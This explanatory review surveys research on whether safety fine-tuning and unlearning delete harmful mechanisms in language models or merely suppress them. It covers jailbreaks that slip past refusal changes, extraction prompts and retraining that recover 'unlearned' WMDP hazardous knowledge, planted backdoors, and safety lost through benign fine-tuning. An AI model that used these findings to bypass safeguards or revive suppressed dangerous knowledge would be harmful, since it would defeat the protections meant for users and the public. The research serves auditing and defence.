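*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses an artificial task that is closer to real safety training than counting letters is. Each input combines an operation with something to apply it to, because whether a request is safe depends on both. For example, designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The network learned to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a special token that stood for refusal.

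The researchers compared three methods: training on examples of the desired response, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and a form of unlearning. All three made small changes to the feed-forward layers, and the changes had a similar structure. If W is a layer's table of weights before safety training and ΔW is the change, the layer's output for an input x becomes

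(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

ΔWx was close to zero for safe inputs but larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed mostly in directions that W could not produce.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two inputs and two outputs. W copies the first input to the first output and keeps the second output at zero. The second input is positive only for unsafe requests, and ΔW adds half of that input to the second output.

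| Input | Output before safety training | Output after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request: (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Unsafe request: (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |

Later layers can use the second output as a signal to refuse. But the first output is still 3, the result of the original computation.

A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot produce some output directions, so even a random change would point partly in those directions. The researchers therefore compared safety training with ordinary training to follow instructions, and found that changes from safety training pointed in those directions much more strongly.

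They also scaled the change that safety training made to a layer, using W + αΔW, where α = 0 gives the original layer and α = 1 gives the safety-trained one. Increasing α made the model refuse unsafe requests more reliably but hardly changed how it responded to safe ones. For the method that used only examples, raising α above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe requests.

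This structure also helps explain why jailbreaks work. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe requests, so ΔW had little effect and the model processed the request much as it would have before safety training. On the artificial task, different kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time against one DPO-trained network.

Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Activations for safe and unsafe requests were further apart in the chat versions than in the pretrained versions, especially in deeper layers. However, Meta's chat training also taught these models to follow instructions, so this comparison, unlike the artificial task, cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

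### Routing around toxic neurons

Researchers have to find a harmful mechanism in a language model trained on real text before they can see what fine-tuning does to it. Lee, Bai and colleagues did this for toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They studied GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each.

Researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one neuron's output vector from the activations in the last layer lowered the score to 0.305, which is good evidence that the vector contributes to toxic output.

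The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208, but its weights barely changed. Every set of weights they compared, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Those neurons could still promote toxic words, but they now activated much less.

A neuron's activation depends on x·k, where x is the running total that the neuron reads and k is its list of input weights. DPO left k almost unchanged but shifted x by some amount δ, so the weighted sum became

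(x + δ)·k = x·k + δ·k

Suppose x·k was 2, which would activate the neuron strongly. If 10,000 neurons in earlier layers each lower it by 0.00025, together they lower it by 2.5, to −0.5, and the neuron is nearly off. Even a thorough search of those 10,000 neurons would find none that had changed substantially.

Much of the shift came from nearly inactive neurons, whose activations in GPT-2 are slightly negative. DPO moved many of these neurons' output vectors in the direction opposite to δ. Multiplying by a negative activation reversed the direction, so the neurons' contributions shifted toward δ. Each neuron contributed very little, so the model's other behaviour was mostly preserved.

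To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues strengthened the responses of just seven toxic neurons. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its value before DPO, with no loss of fluency. DPO had suppressed the toxic mechanism without removing it.

### Why training tends to make small changes

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually takes small steps. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ therefore move it by at most about 0.01, and usually much less, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel. Any solution gradient descent finds in that time must be close to the pretrained weights.

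Training also puts less pressure on a model once its behaviour is good enough. For each pair of responses, DPO minimises

L = −log σ(z), where z = β(log P − log N)

Here P is the probability of the preferred response under the current model divided by its probability under the original, and N is the same ratio for the rejected response. The constant β sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gradient with respect to z has size σ(−z), which is 0.5 when training begins and about 0.0067, or 75 times smaller, when z reaches 5. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two responses, so bypassing a toxic mechanism can lower the loss as much as deleting it.

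Suppressing a mechanism can protect it from further training. If changes elsewhere in the network keep a neuron off or nearly off on unsafe prompts, those prompts produce little or no gradient for its output weights. More training on the same prompts may then change the mechanism very little, even if it would have changed substantially had it stayed active.

Developers' efforts to preserve a model's other abilities also favour small changes. DPO is derived from an objective that penalises departures from the original model's predictions. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this penalty explains why they found tiny changes throughout GPT-2, while the letter-counting experiments, which had no such penalty, produced more concentrated wrappers. The penalty applies to predictions and not directly to weights, so it would still allow large changes inside a model that cancelled out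 in the output.

Fine-tuning may do more than add a wrapper. In the letter-counting experiments, a tenfold higher learning rate sometimes made the old ability harder to find with a probe. In the compiled networks, the higher rate also changed which letters the attention parts read, but only when the shortcut was unavailable. Fine-tuning altered the old computation more when it used larger steps and could not get the right answer by reusing what was already there.

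### Newer and larger models

The letter-counting networks had a few clearly defined abilities, and some had a shortcut that made a wrapper especially useful. A large language model has many overlapping abilities, and its developers may train it on far more varied safety data. The experiments on artificial tasks show that wrappers can form and how to detect them, but can't show how often wrappers form in large models. GPT-2 medium learned from real text, but it is tiny by current standards.

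Research on newer models gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what is already in the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned open models with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models had deliberately planted problems, including backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger) and emergent misalignment (broader misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour). Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

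This reuse helps with auditing because, if an auditor knows what a neuron did in the base model, a change in that neuron is a clue to what fine-tuning taught. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to find the neurons behind planted behaviours and to build methods that help an auditor discover a hidden behaviour from the weights. An auditor might then find a mechanism that no test prompt had triggered. But the method needs a copy of the base model, and narrow training to plant one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a mechanism acquired during broad training. The method is also less suited to finding a harmful mechanism that pretraining created and fine-tuning left alone, because it reveals what fine-tuning changed.

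The type of safety training also affects what changes. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three methods of fine-tuning on three base models. One used examples of good responses, another used examples that also contained reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third was ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the share of harmful requests, including jailbreak attempts, that the model answered harmfully. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused.

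| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66% / 6% | 72% / 0% | 33% / 17% |
| Examples | 34% / 60% | 31% / 36% | 7% / 62% |
| Examples with reasoning | 7% / 43% | 8% / 1% | 4% / 24% |
| ORPO | 1% / 34% | 0% / 32% | 4% / 32% |

These figures depend heavily on the test. On a separate set of 2,000 jailbreaks, the Llama model trained with reasoning still gave harmful answers 45% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the base model.

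To find out how each model computed its refusals, the researchers compared its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the averages in each layer gives that layer's "refusal direction". In all three base models, ORPO and training on examples produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

They also used activation patching, which copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another to see whether the output changes. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after training on plain examples was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the feed-forward part of a late layer, which strongly promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward parts. In Gemma, the effects were fairly even across components after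 training on plain examples and after ORPO, but uneven after training with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training methods, but some of the contrast between ORPO and the other methods may come from the data. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so they trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. The comparison between examples with and without reasoning is less confounded.

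The study examines how models refuse, so it does not show what happened to the knowledge needed for the harmful answers. For that, Nguyen and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2025), who found that post-training changed models' refusal directions but preserved their representations of knowledge. This fits the wrapper account, although a model could keep its knowledge and still lose some other harmful mechanism. The comparison mainly shows that refusal does not have one standard structure, so an inspection method that works after one kind of safety training may need changes after another.

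### Safety mechanisms can be hidden too

Fine-tuning can also hide mechanisms that developers want to keep. Training a chatbot for a specialised purpose often makes it less safe. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such training deletes the safety mechanisms. They studied versions of Llama and Qwen trained on long chains of reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1.

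On one set of harmful requests, both reasoning models gave harmful answers 29% of the time. Adding a few demonstrations of safe behaviour to the prompt reduced this to 1%, but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 11 percentage points. Two other safety prompts reduced harmful answers less and lowered mathematics accuracy by 5 to 13 points. Li and colleagues took this trade-off as a hint that reasoning might be masking safety.

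The researchers next removed the parts of the network that mattered for reasoning but not for a separate set of safe responses. The models became clearly safer, while removing a random 20% of the network made little difference. They concluded that reasoning training had left the safety mechanisms in place but had amplified other mechanisms that masked them.

The evidence for this conclusion has some gaps. A safety prompt may make a model safer simply because the model follows instructions, even if no older safety mechanism is involved. In the pruning experiment, the researchers spared the parts that mattered most for safe responses, but they didn't protect any parts in the random-pruning comparison. A better control would spare the same parts and remove a random selection of the others. Li and colleagues also note that the R1-based models did not start from safety-trained versions of Llama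 and Qwen. The tendency to refuse may therefore come from pretraining rather than from earlier safety training that reasoning then concealed.

The safe behaviour was easy to strengthen, whatever its origin. The researchers trained small add-on sets of weights in a few layers so that the model's activations on harmful prompts would resemble those of the pruned, safer version. This made four reasoning models safer without making them worse at reasoning, and it also worked on a medical model. The result is encouraging for developers who want to repair a model, but it also means that a safety test run before specialised training may be a poor guide to the model's safety afterwards.

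### What would count as removal?

If researchers have already located a mechanism, they can compare its weights before and after training. Lee and colleagues could rule out removal this way because the toxic neurons had hardly changed. Proving removal is harder, because even if the known neurons were damaged, others might do the same job. Shilov and colleagues, for example, found six neurons that promote vowels after "an".

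Probes are useful but can mislead. A probe may recover information that the model no longer uses, or derive it from other information in the activations. A linear probe may also miss information stored in a form that a simple formula cannot extract. Pruning gives better causal evidence when it brings an ability back, as it did in the letter-counting networks. When it doesn't, the ability may still be present, because researchers may have pruned the wrong neurons.

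Reverse fine-tuning avoids the need to locate the mechanism. One can summarise the result as a ratio:

R = training steps the treated model needs / training steps a control model needs

A control model never had the mechanism but is otherwise as similar as possible to the treated model. If R is close to 1, the treated model gained no advantage from having had the mechanism, as expected if the mechanism was removed. If R is much lower, something useful probably remained. In the letter-counting experiment, R was between about 0.02 and 0.67.

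Researchers should measure progress throughout the retraining. The two story-writing models in the earlier table began and ended with similar shares of stories with twists, so they differed visibly only in between. Researchers should also try several sets of retraining data and several learning rates, because a value near 1 under one procedure does not rule out faster recovery under another.

This test is hard to run on large models. Jain and colleagues could train a small model on stories without twists using little compute, but a true control for a frontier model would require another full pretraining run with the relevant text removed. Researchers usually have to use a weaker comparison, such as a different model or knowledge that the model was unlikely to have learned, so a difference in relearning speed may have other causes.

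## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Removal is easier to test when developers name their target in advance, as they do in unlearning. They collect a *forget set* of texts or questions containing the knowledge they want the model to lose, and a *retain set* that represents what it should keep. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) defines the usual goal as a model indistinguishable from one trained only on the retain set. If developers can't reach this goal for knowledge they have identified, ordinary safety training is unlikely to remove harmful mechanisms that nobody has identified.

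### How unlearning works

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on its training text. *Gradient ascent* raises the loss on the forget set, which makes that text less likely. The loss on a text with probability p is −log p, so halving p always adds about 0.69, however small p already is. Because the loss has no maximum, gradient ascent can keep pushing until the model can't write sensibly about anything. Developers therefore usually add a term for the retain set:

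L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

This version is called gradient difference. A larger α protects the model's other abilities better but weakens the unlearning.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal representations instead. Let h(x) be the activations in a chosen layer when the model reads text x, and let h₀(x) be the activations in the original model. RMU minimises

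L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c is a large number. When the model reads text like the forget set, later layers receive roughly the same meaningless pattern whatever the text says. When it reads other text, they receive what they always did.

A third family of methods borrows from preference training. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats answers from the forget set as rejected responses and keeps only the half of DPO that deals with rejection. If N is again the probability of the rejected response divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is

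L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log N)

The gradient with respect to log N is 2N^β/(1 + N^β). It equals 1 when training begins, the same as for gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.18 once the response is ten billion times less likely than before. Because the gradient shrinks, NPO is less likely than gradient ascent to wreck the model. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) introduced SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model. AltPO also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers.

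As with DPO, training can lower any of these losses by bypassing the knowledge instead of deleting it. A thin wrapper like those in the letter-counting networks may be enough to lower the loss.

### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and a test that many later studies have used. The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

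Researchers also check what else the model has lost, often with MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects. Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered WMDP scores while maintaining general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science. They suggested that unlearning might be a concrete way to reduce misuse.

A model that scores 25% after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but be unable to use it because the topic disrupts its computation.

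### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Consider a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, then the weights give no clue to which year is right. In symbols,

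I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and Y is the right answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They choose facts that are independent of one another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help you work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. They apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth.

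If unlearning removed the facts, retraining on some of them should restore only those, and the model should still be guessing on the rest. If unlearning only gave the model a general tendency to get such questions wrong, retraining can undo that tendency, and the held-out answers will reappear too. Those answers must have been in the weights all along, because the retraining data doesn't contain or imply them. This test also avoids the main difficulty with measuring relearning speed, which is the need for a control model that never had the knowledge.

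Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU, and 785 questions left over from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP after strict filtering for overlap. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since losing a fact should mean losing it in every format. Their measure was

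Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are measured on the held-out facts. The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format can't explain a high recovery rate. When unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

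Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scores 60% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. But a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model has recovered 28 points out of 35, or 80%, so most of the knowledge has survived by either measure.

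Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, yet retraining still recovered much of the model's knowledge of dates. The need to preserve the model's other abilities therefore does not fully explain why the methods failed.

Deeb and Roger ran two further experiments to check the test. In the first, they invented people with random birth years, so that one person's birth year gave no information about another's. They then retrained a model that had never learned any of these birthdays on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, given a margin of error of about 5.5 points. So retraining on some birthdays taught the model little or nothing about the others.

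For the second, they hid knowledge deliberately. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The knowledge therefore had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

The birthdays also produced the best result for unlearning. When a model had learned them through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so these methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is relatively superficial and easy to reverse. They warn that benchmarks that test unlearning on invented facts learned through fine-tuning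 may overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining. Such tests can also be sensitive to small errors in the data. Retraining had recovered the birthdays in an earlier version of their dataset, which accidentally contained a few duplicate names.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because retraining on some facts might not expose the others if unlearning hid each fact separately in a different part of the network. It is also hard to be sure that real facts are independent. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests put new information into the model, making it hard to tell what the model already knew. Deeb and Roger addressed this well for the birthdays by running the test on a model that had never learned them. For WMDP, they had no such model and relied on their filtering.

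### How 23 unlearned models hid their knowledge

Retraining can show that knowledge survived, but not what kept it out of the model's answers. In the second case study of their work on fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons responsible. They took public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) in which other researchers had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and compared each one's neurons with those of the model before unlearning. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The detailed figures here come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study.

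Shone and Dunlap scored 23 checkpoints in two ways. The usual way is to show the model a question with four options and see which letter it picks. Some checkpoints scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, which looks like successful unlearning. The other way is to remove the letters and compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

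A model that had lost the knowledge would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time. On 800 questions, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, so luck can't account for a score above 50%. Some right answers may sound more plausible than the alternatives, which would help even a model without the knowledge, but plausibility would have to be a very good guide to raise its score from 25% to above 50%.

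Shone and Dunlap found that the checkpoints hid knowledge in two main ways. In some checkpoints, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the model's internal computation, much as RMU's loss encourages, so the model can't use its knowledge. They compare this to a backdoor. The checkpoints that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way.

In other checkpoints, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network, and then late layers suppressed it. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which was designed to resist later retraining, all worked this way. They had increased the activations of some neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of hundreds for TAR.

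In a few checkpoints, the hiding depended on very few neurons. When Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

This experiment restores some of the old model's neurons, but those neurons probably did not contain the missing knowledge, because knowledge of a fact is usually spread widely. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If restoring a few dozen neurons can bring back answers to assorted questions, those neurons were probably blocking knowledge held elsewhere.

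Another of their experiments avoids this objection. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap removed only this shift, without restoring any old weights. According to 凤凰网, the models then ranked the right answer first on between 72% and 84% of questions, up from between 32% and 47%. Removing one direction can't teach a model hundreds of facts about cybersecurity, so most of this knowledge must have been there already.

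This kind of switch is also a fragile safeguard because it responds to text that looks related to cybersecurity. It might miss a dangerous question phrased in an unusual way, just as refusal training fails to stop jailbreaks whose activations resemble those of safe requests. Harmless computer security work could also trigger it.

### Getting forgotten answers by asking differently

Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge without changing a model's weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, taught a small Llama model facts about 200 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then had it unlearn two of those authors. TOFU has 20 questions about each author. A second language model tried to extract the answers with eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, claims of authority and hypothetical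 questions. When a prompt failed, it revised the prompt and tried again.

A third model, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted scores above 0.2 as leaks. The table also gives Forget Quality, TOFU's standard score, which measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model trained only on the other authors.

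| Method | Forget Quality (1 is best) | Leaks, all eight kinds of prompt | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

Before unlearning, the same prompts made the model leak 87.5% of the time. By this measure, unlearning achieved very little, even where Forget Quality was nearly perfect.

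However, 84.3% is the share of 320 responses that the judge counted as leaks, not the share of forgotten facts that the researchers recovered, and the judge made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, without seeing the scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. For example, it gave a score of 0.739 to a response that said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

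Some answers were also easy to guess. In one of the paper's main examples, a model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had not been trained on any information about this author could guess that from the surname. It could probably also guess that the author is male, another answer in the hand check.

The experiment lacks a control model that was never trained on the two authors. Such a model's responses to the same prompts would show how many "leaks" come from good guesses and from the judge's errors. The comparison with the original model shows only that unlearning made little difference to the score. A control score of 20% would make the results strong evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, while a score of 60% would make that evidence much weaker.

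Direct questions, which do little more than ask for a factual answer, still produced leaks about 80% of the time. The gap between Forget Quality and the leak rate may therefore come more from how the two are measured than from clever prompts. Forget Quality compares probabilities, while the judge scores the model's written answers and gives credit for partial ones.

Even so, some of the responses are impossible to guess and hard to explain unless knowledge survived. After unlearning with AltPO, the model said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, in almost exactly the reference answer's wording. After NPO, it reproduced a long sentence about how another invented author's parents had influenced his writing. The results are also notable because TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger had found that two of their three methods worked much better on such facts.

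Translating the questions into seven other languages, without trying to trick the model, produced leaks only 2.95% of the time. Gupta and colleagues caution against comparing this rate directly with the others, because they measured it by counting overlapping words instead of using the judge.

### Switching off features for hazardous knowledge

The methods described so far use gradient descent to determine what to change. Sparse autoencoders are more targeted, at least in theory. If a latent represents knowledge about viruses, researchers could find it, confirm what it does and reduce its activation.

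In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Google models with the biology questions from WMDP. They used only the questions each model could already answer, which left 172 of the 1,273 for the older model and 522 for the newer one.

Setting a biology latent to zero was ineffective. To make a model fail the questions, Farrell and colleagues had to force the latent to a negative value, which it never takes in normal use. If a latent has activation a and direction d, then forcing it to a value t changes the model's activations from x to

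x′ = x + (t − a)d

Suppose a is 5. Setting the latent to zero subtracts 5d, which removes its contribution. Setting it to −20 subtracts 25d, which pushes the model's activations far past that point. Setting it to zero was not enough, which suggests that the model also represented the information elsewhere, either in other latents or in the part of its activations that the dictionary couldn't reconstruct. The negative value probably worked by interfering with the computation, which makes it more like RMU than deletion.

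Changing individual latents could make a model fail some of the questions with minimal side effects outside biology. Covering several topics required changing several latents at once, which caused side effects as large as RMU's or larger. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the intervention method would have to improve before the approach could compete.

A later method had better results. In *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) intervened only under certain conditions, so that the method need not disturb every piece of text. They report that this made a model less able to answer harmful questions while retaining its performance on harmless ones. They say the results should restore some optimism about using sparse autoencoders for unlearning.

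Neither of these methods removes knowledge in Deeb and Roger's sense, because they change the activations while the model runs and leave its weights as they were. The easiest way around them is to run the model without the autoencoder, which anyone with a copy of the weights can do. CRISP (Ashuach et al., 2025), which *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) cites, tries to make the change persist without the autoencoder by training the model itself to keep the chosen latents quiet. But the model could learn to do this without losing the knowledge behind those latents, just as DPO kept GPT-2's toxic neurons quiet while leaving their weights almost unchanged.

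### What a low score can mean

Nine of the 23 checkpoints that Shone and Dunlap tested ranked the right answer first on no more than half of the questions they had known. At least some of these nine probably still contained the knowledge. The K-FADE and CUT checkpoints ranked the right answer first only 32% to 47% of the time, which puts them among the nine if those percentages refer to the questions that the models had known. Removing one direction brought most of their answers back, so the knowledge had been hidden, even though these models did badly on both tests.

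The other checkpoints among the nine might have lost the knowledge, or they might have hidden it in a way that no one has undone. The retraining test could help distinguish these possibilities. The numbers also don't measure how often unlearning works in general, since several of the 23 checkpoints can come from the same method.

They do show a problem with choosing methods by their multiple-choice scores. The checkpoints with a hidden switch did best on the usual test. A developer who tried many methods and kept the one with the lowest WMDP score might therefore choose the method with the most effective switch instead of the one that removes the most knowledge.

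A very low score can be evidence of knowledge. A model without the relevant knowledge should get about 25% of the answers right by chance. If it got only 5% right, it would have to be identifying the correct options and avoiding them.

Multiple-choice questions can also miss what a model would write in an open-ended answer. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) makes this criticism of WMDP evaluations, and the results of Gupta and colleagues give it some support. For every method they tested, multiple-choice prompts produced fewer leaks than any other kind of prompt. A developer using only that format would have seen leak rates of 45% to 70% instead of 73% to 84%.

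Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily show whether unlearning removed knowledge or hid it. *Suppression is not Deletion* found that linear probes could still tell outdated library functions from current ones in coding models that had unlearned the outdated ones. That alone doesn't show that the models still use the information. Probes can also miss knowledge that is there. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

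All these tests are better suited to facts than to skills. WMDP includes some questions that require skill, such as working out what input would make a piece of code return a particular value. Deeb and Roger excluded these because they rely on similar knowledge, so retraining on some could teach a model to answer the rest. Similarly, their method can't test whether a model has lost an ability such as programming, because practising one part of the skill improves the others.

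## Why do suppressed behaviours return after further training?

Unlearning targets facts, which a developer can list and test one by one, whereas safety training mostly targets behaviours, such as answering dangerous requests or deceiving users. Safety training is rarely the last training a model gets, and a suppressed behaviour can return during later training even if nobody wants it to.

### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

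In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the responses. The share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 7B. Deliberately training the models on a few harmful examples did far more damage, but the Alpaca result was more surprising because nothing in the data encouraged harmful answers.

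Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. A model that gives more harmful answers after further training may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless requests in the original models, then applied those probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

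After fine-tuning on harmless data, the share of harmful requests that a model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The effect depended on the type of data. In the main experiment, the Alpaca dataset weakened refusal in all 21 versions trained on it, while school mathematics problems weakened it in only one of the seven models. When asked to outline a bank robbery, Llama 3.1 8B began to do so after training on Alpaca but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics.

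At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before. In every version, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time, even in a version of Ministral 8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting just before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

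These results suggest that fine-tuning disrupted the step from recognising harm to refusing. However, Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Models can also distinguish harmful requests after pretraining alone, so safety training may not have created the distinction that survived. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate to begin with, and versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

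In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are easy to lose because many are stock phrases. When they gave the chat version of Llama 3 8B 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its responses began with "I cannot provide information". A model can learn such a phrase without connecting it to the content of the request. In their experiments, models learned a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, much as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence.

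The proposed remedy, NEST, trains a model on responses that explain why the particular request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with safe responses. They then trained the models on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that produced harmful answers before and after this second round.

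| Safe responses used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| A chat model's usual responses | 46.5% → 63.8% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| NEST | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST produced the safest models both before and after further training, but it didn't always slow the loss of safety. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points with NEST and by 26 with fixed refusals, so NEST finished with a lower rate only because it started with one. Llama was the only model for which NEST had the smallest rise of the three methods.

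A model that scores well right after safety training can also become unsafe again later. After Zhang and colleagues trained a Mistral chat model with DPO, it gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of requests. Further training on ordinary instructions raised that figure to 75.4%. With NEST's version of the preference data, the figure after further training was still 71.3%.

### Elasticity

Safety examples make up a tiny share of a model's training data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes safety training easy to undo. They use the term *elasticity* for a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

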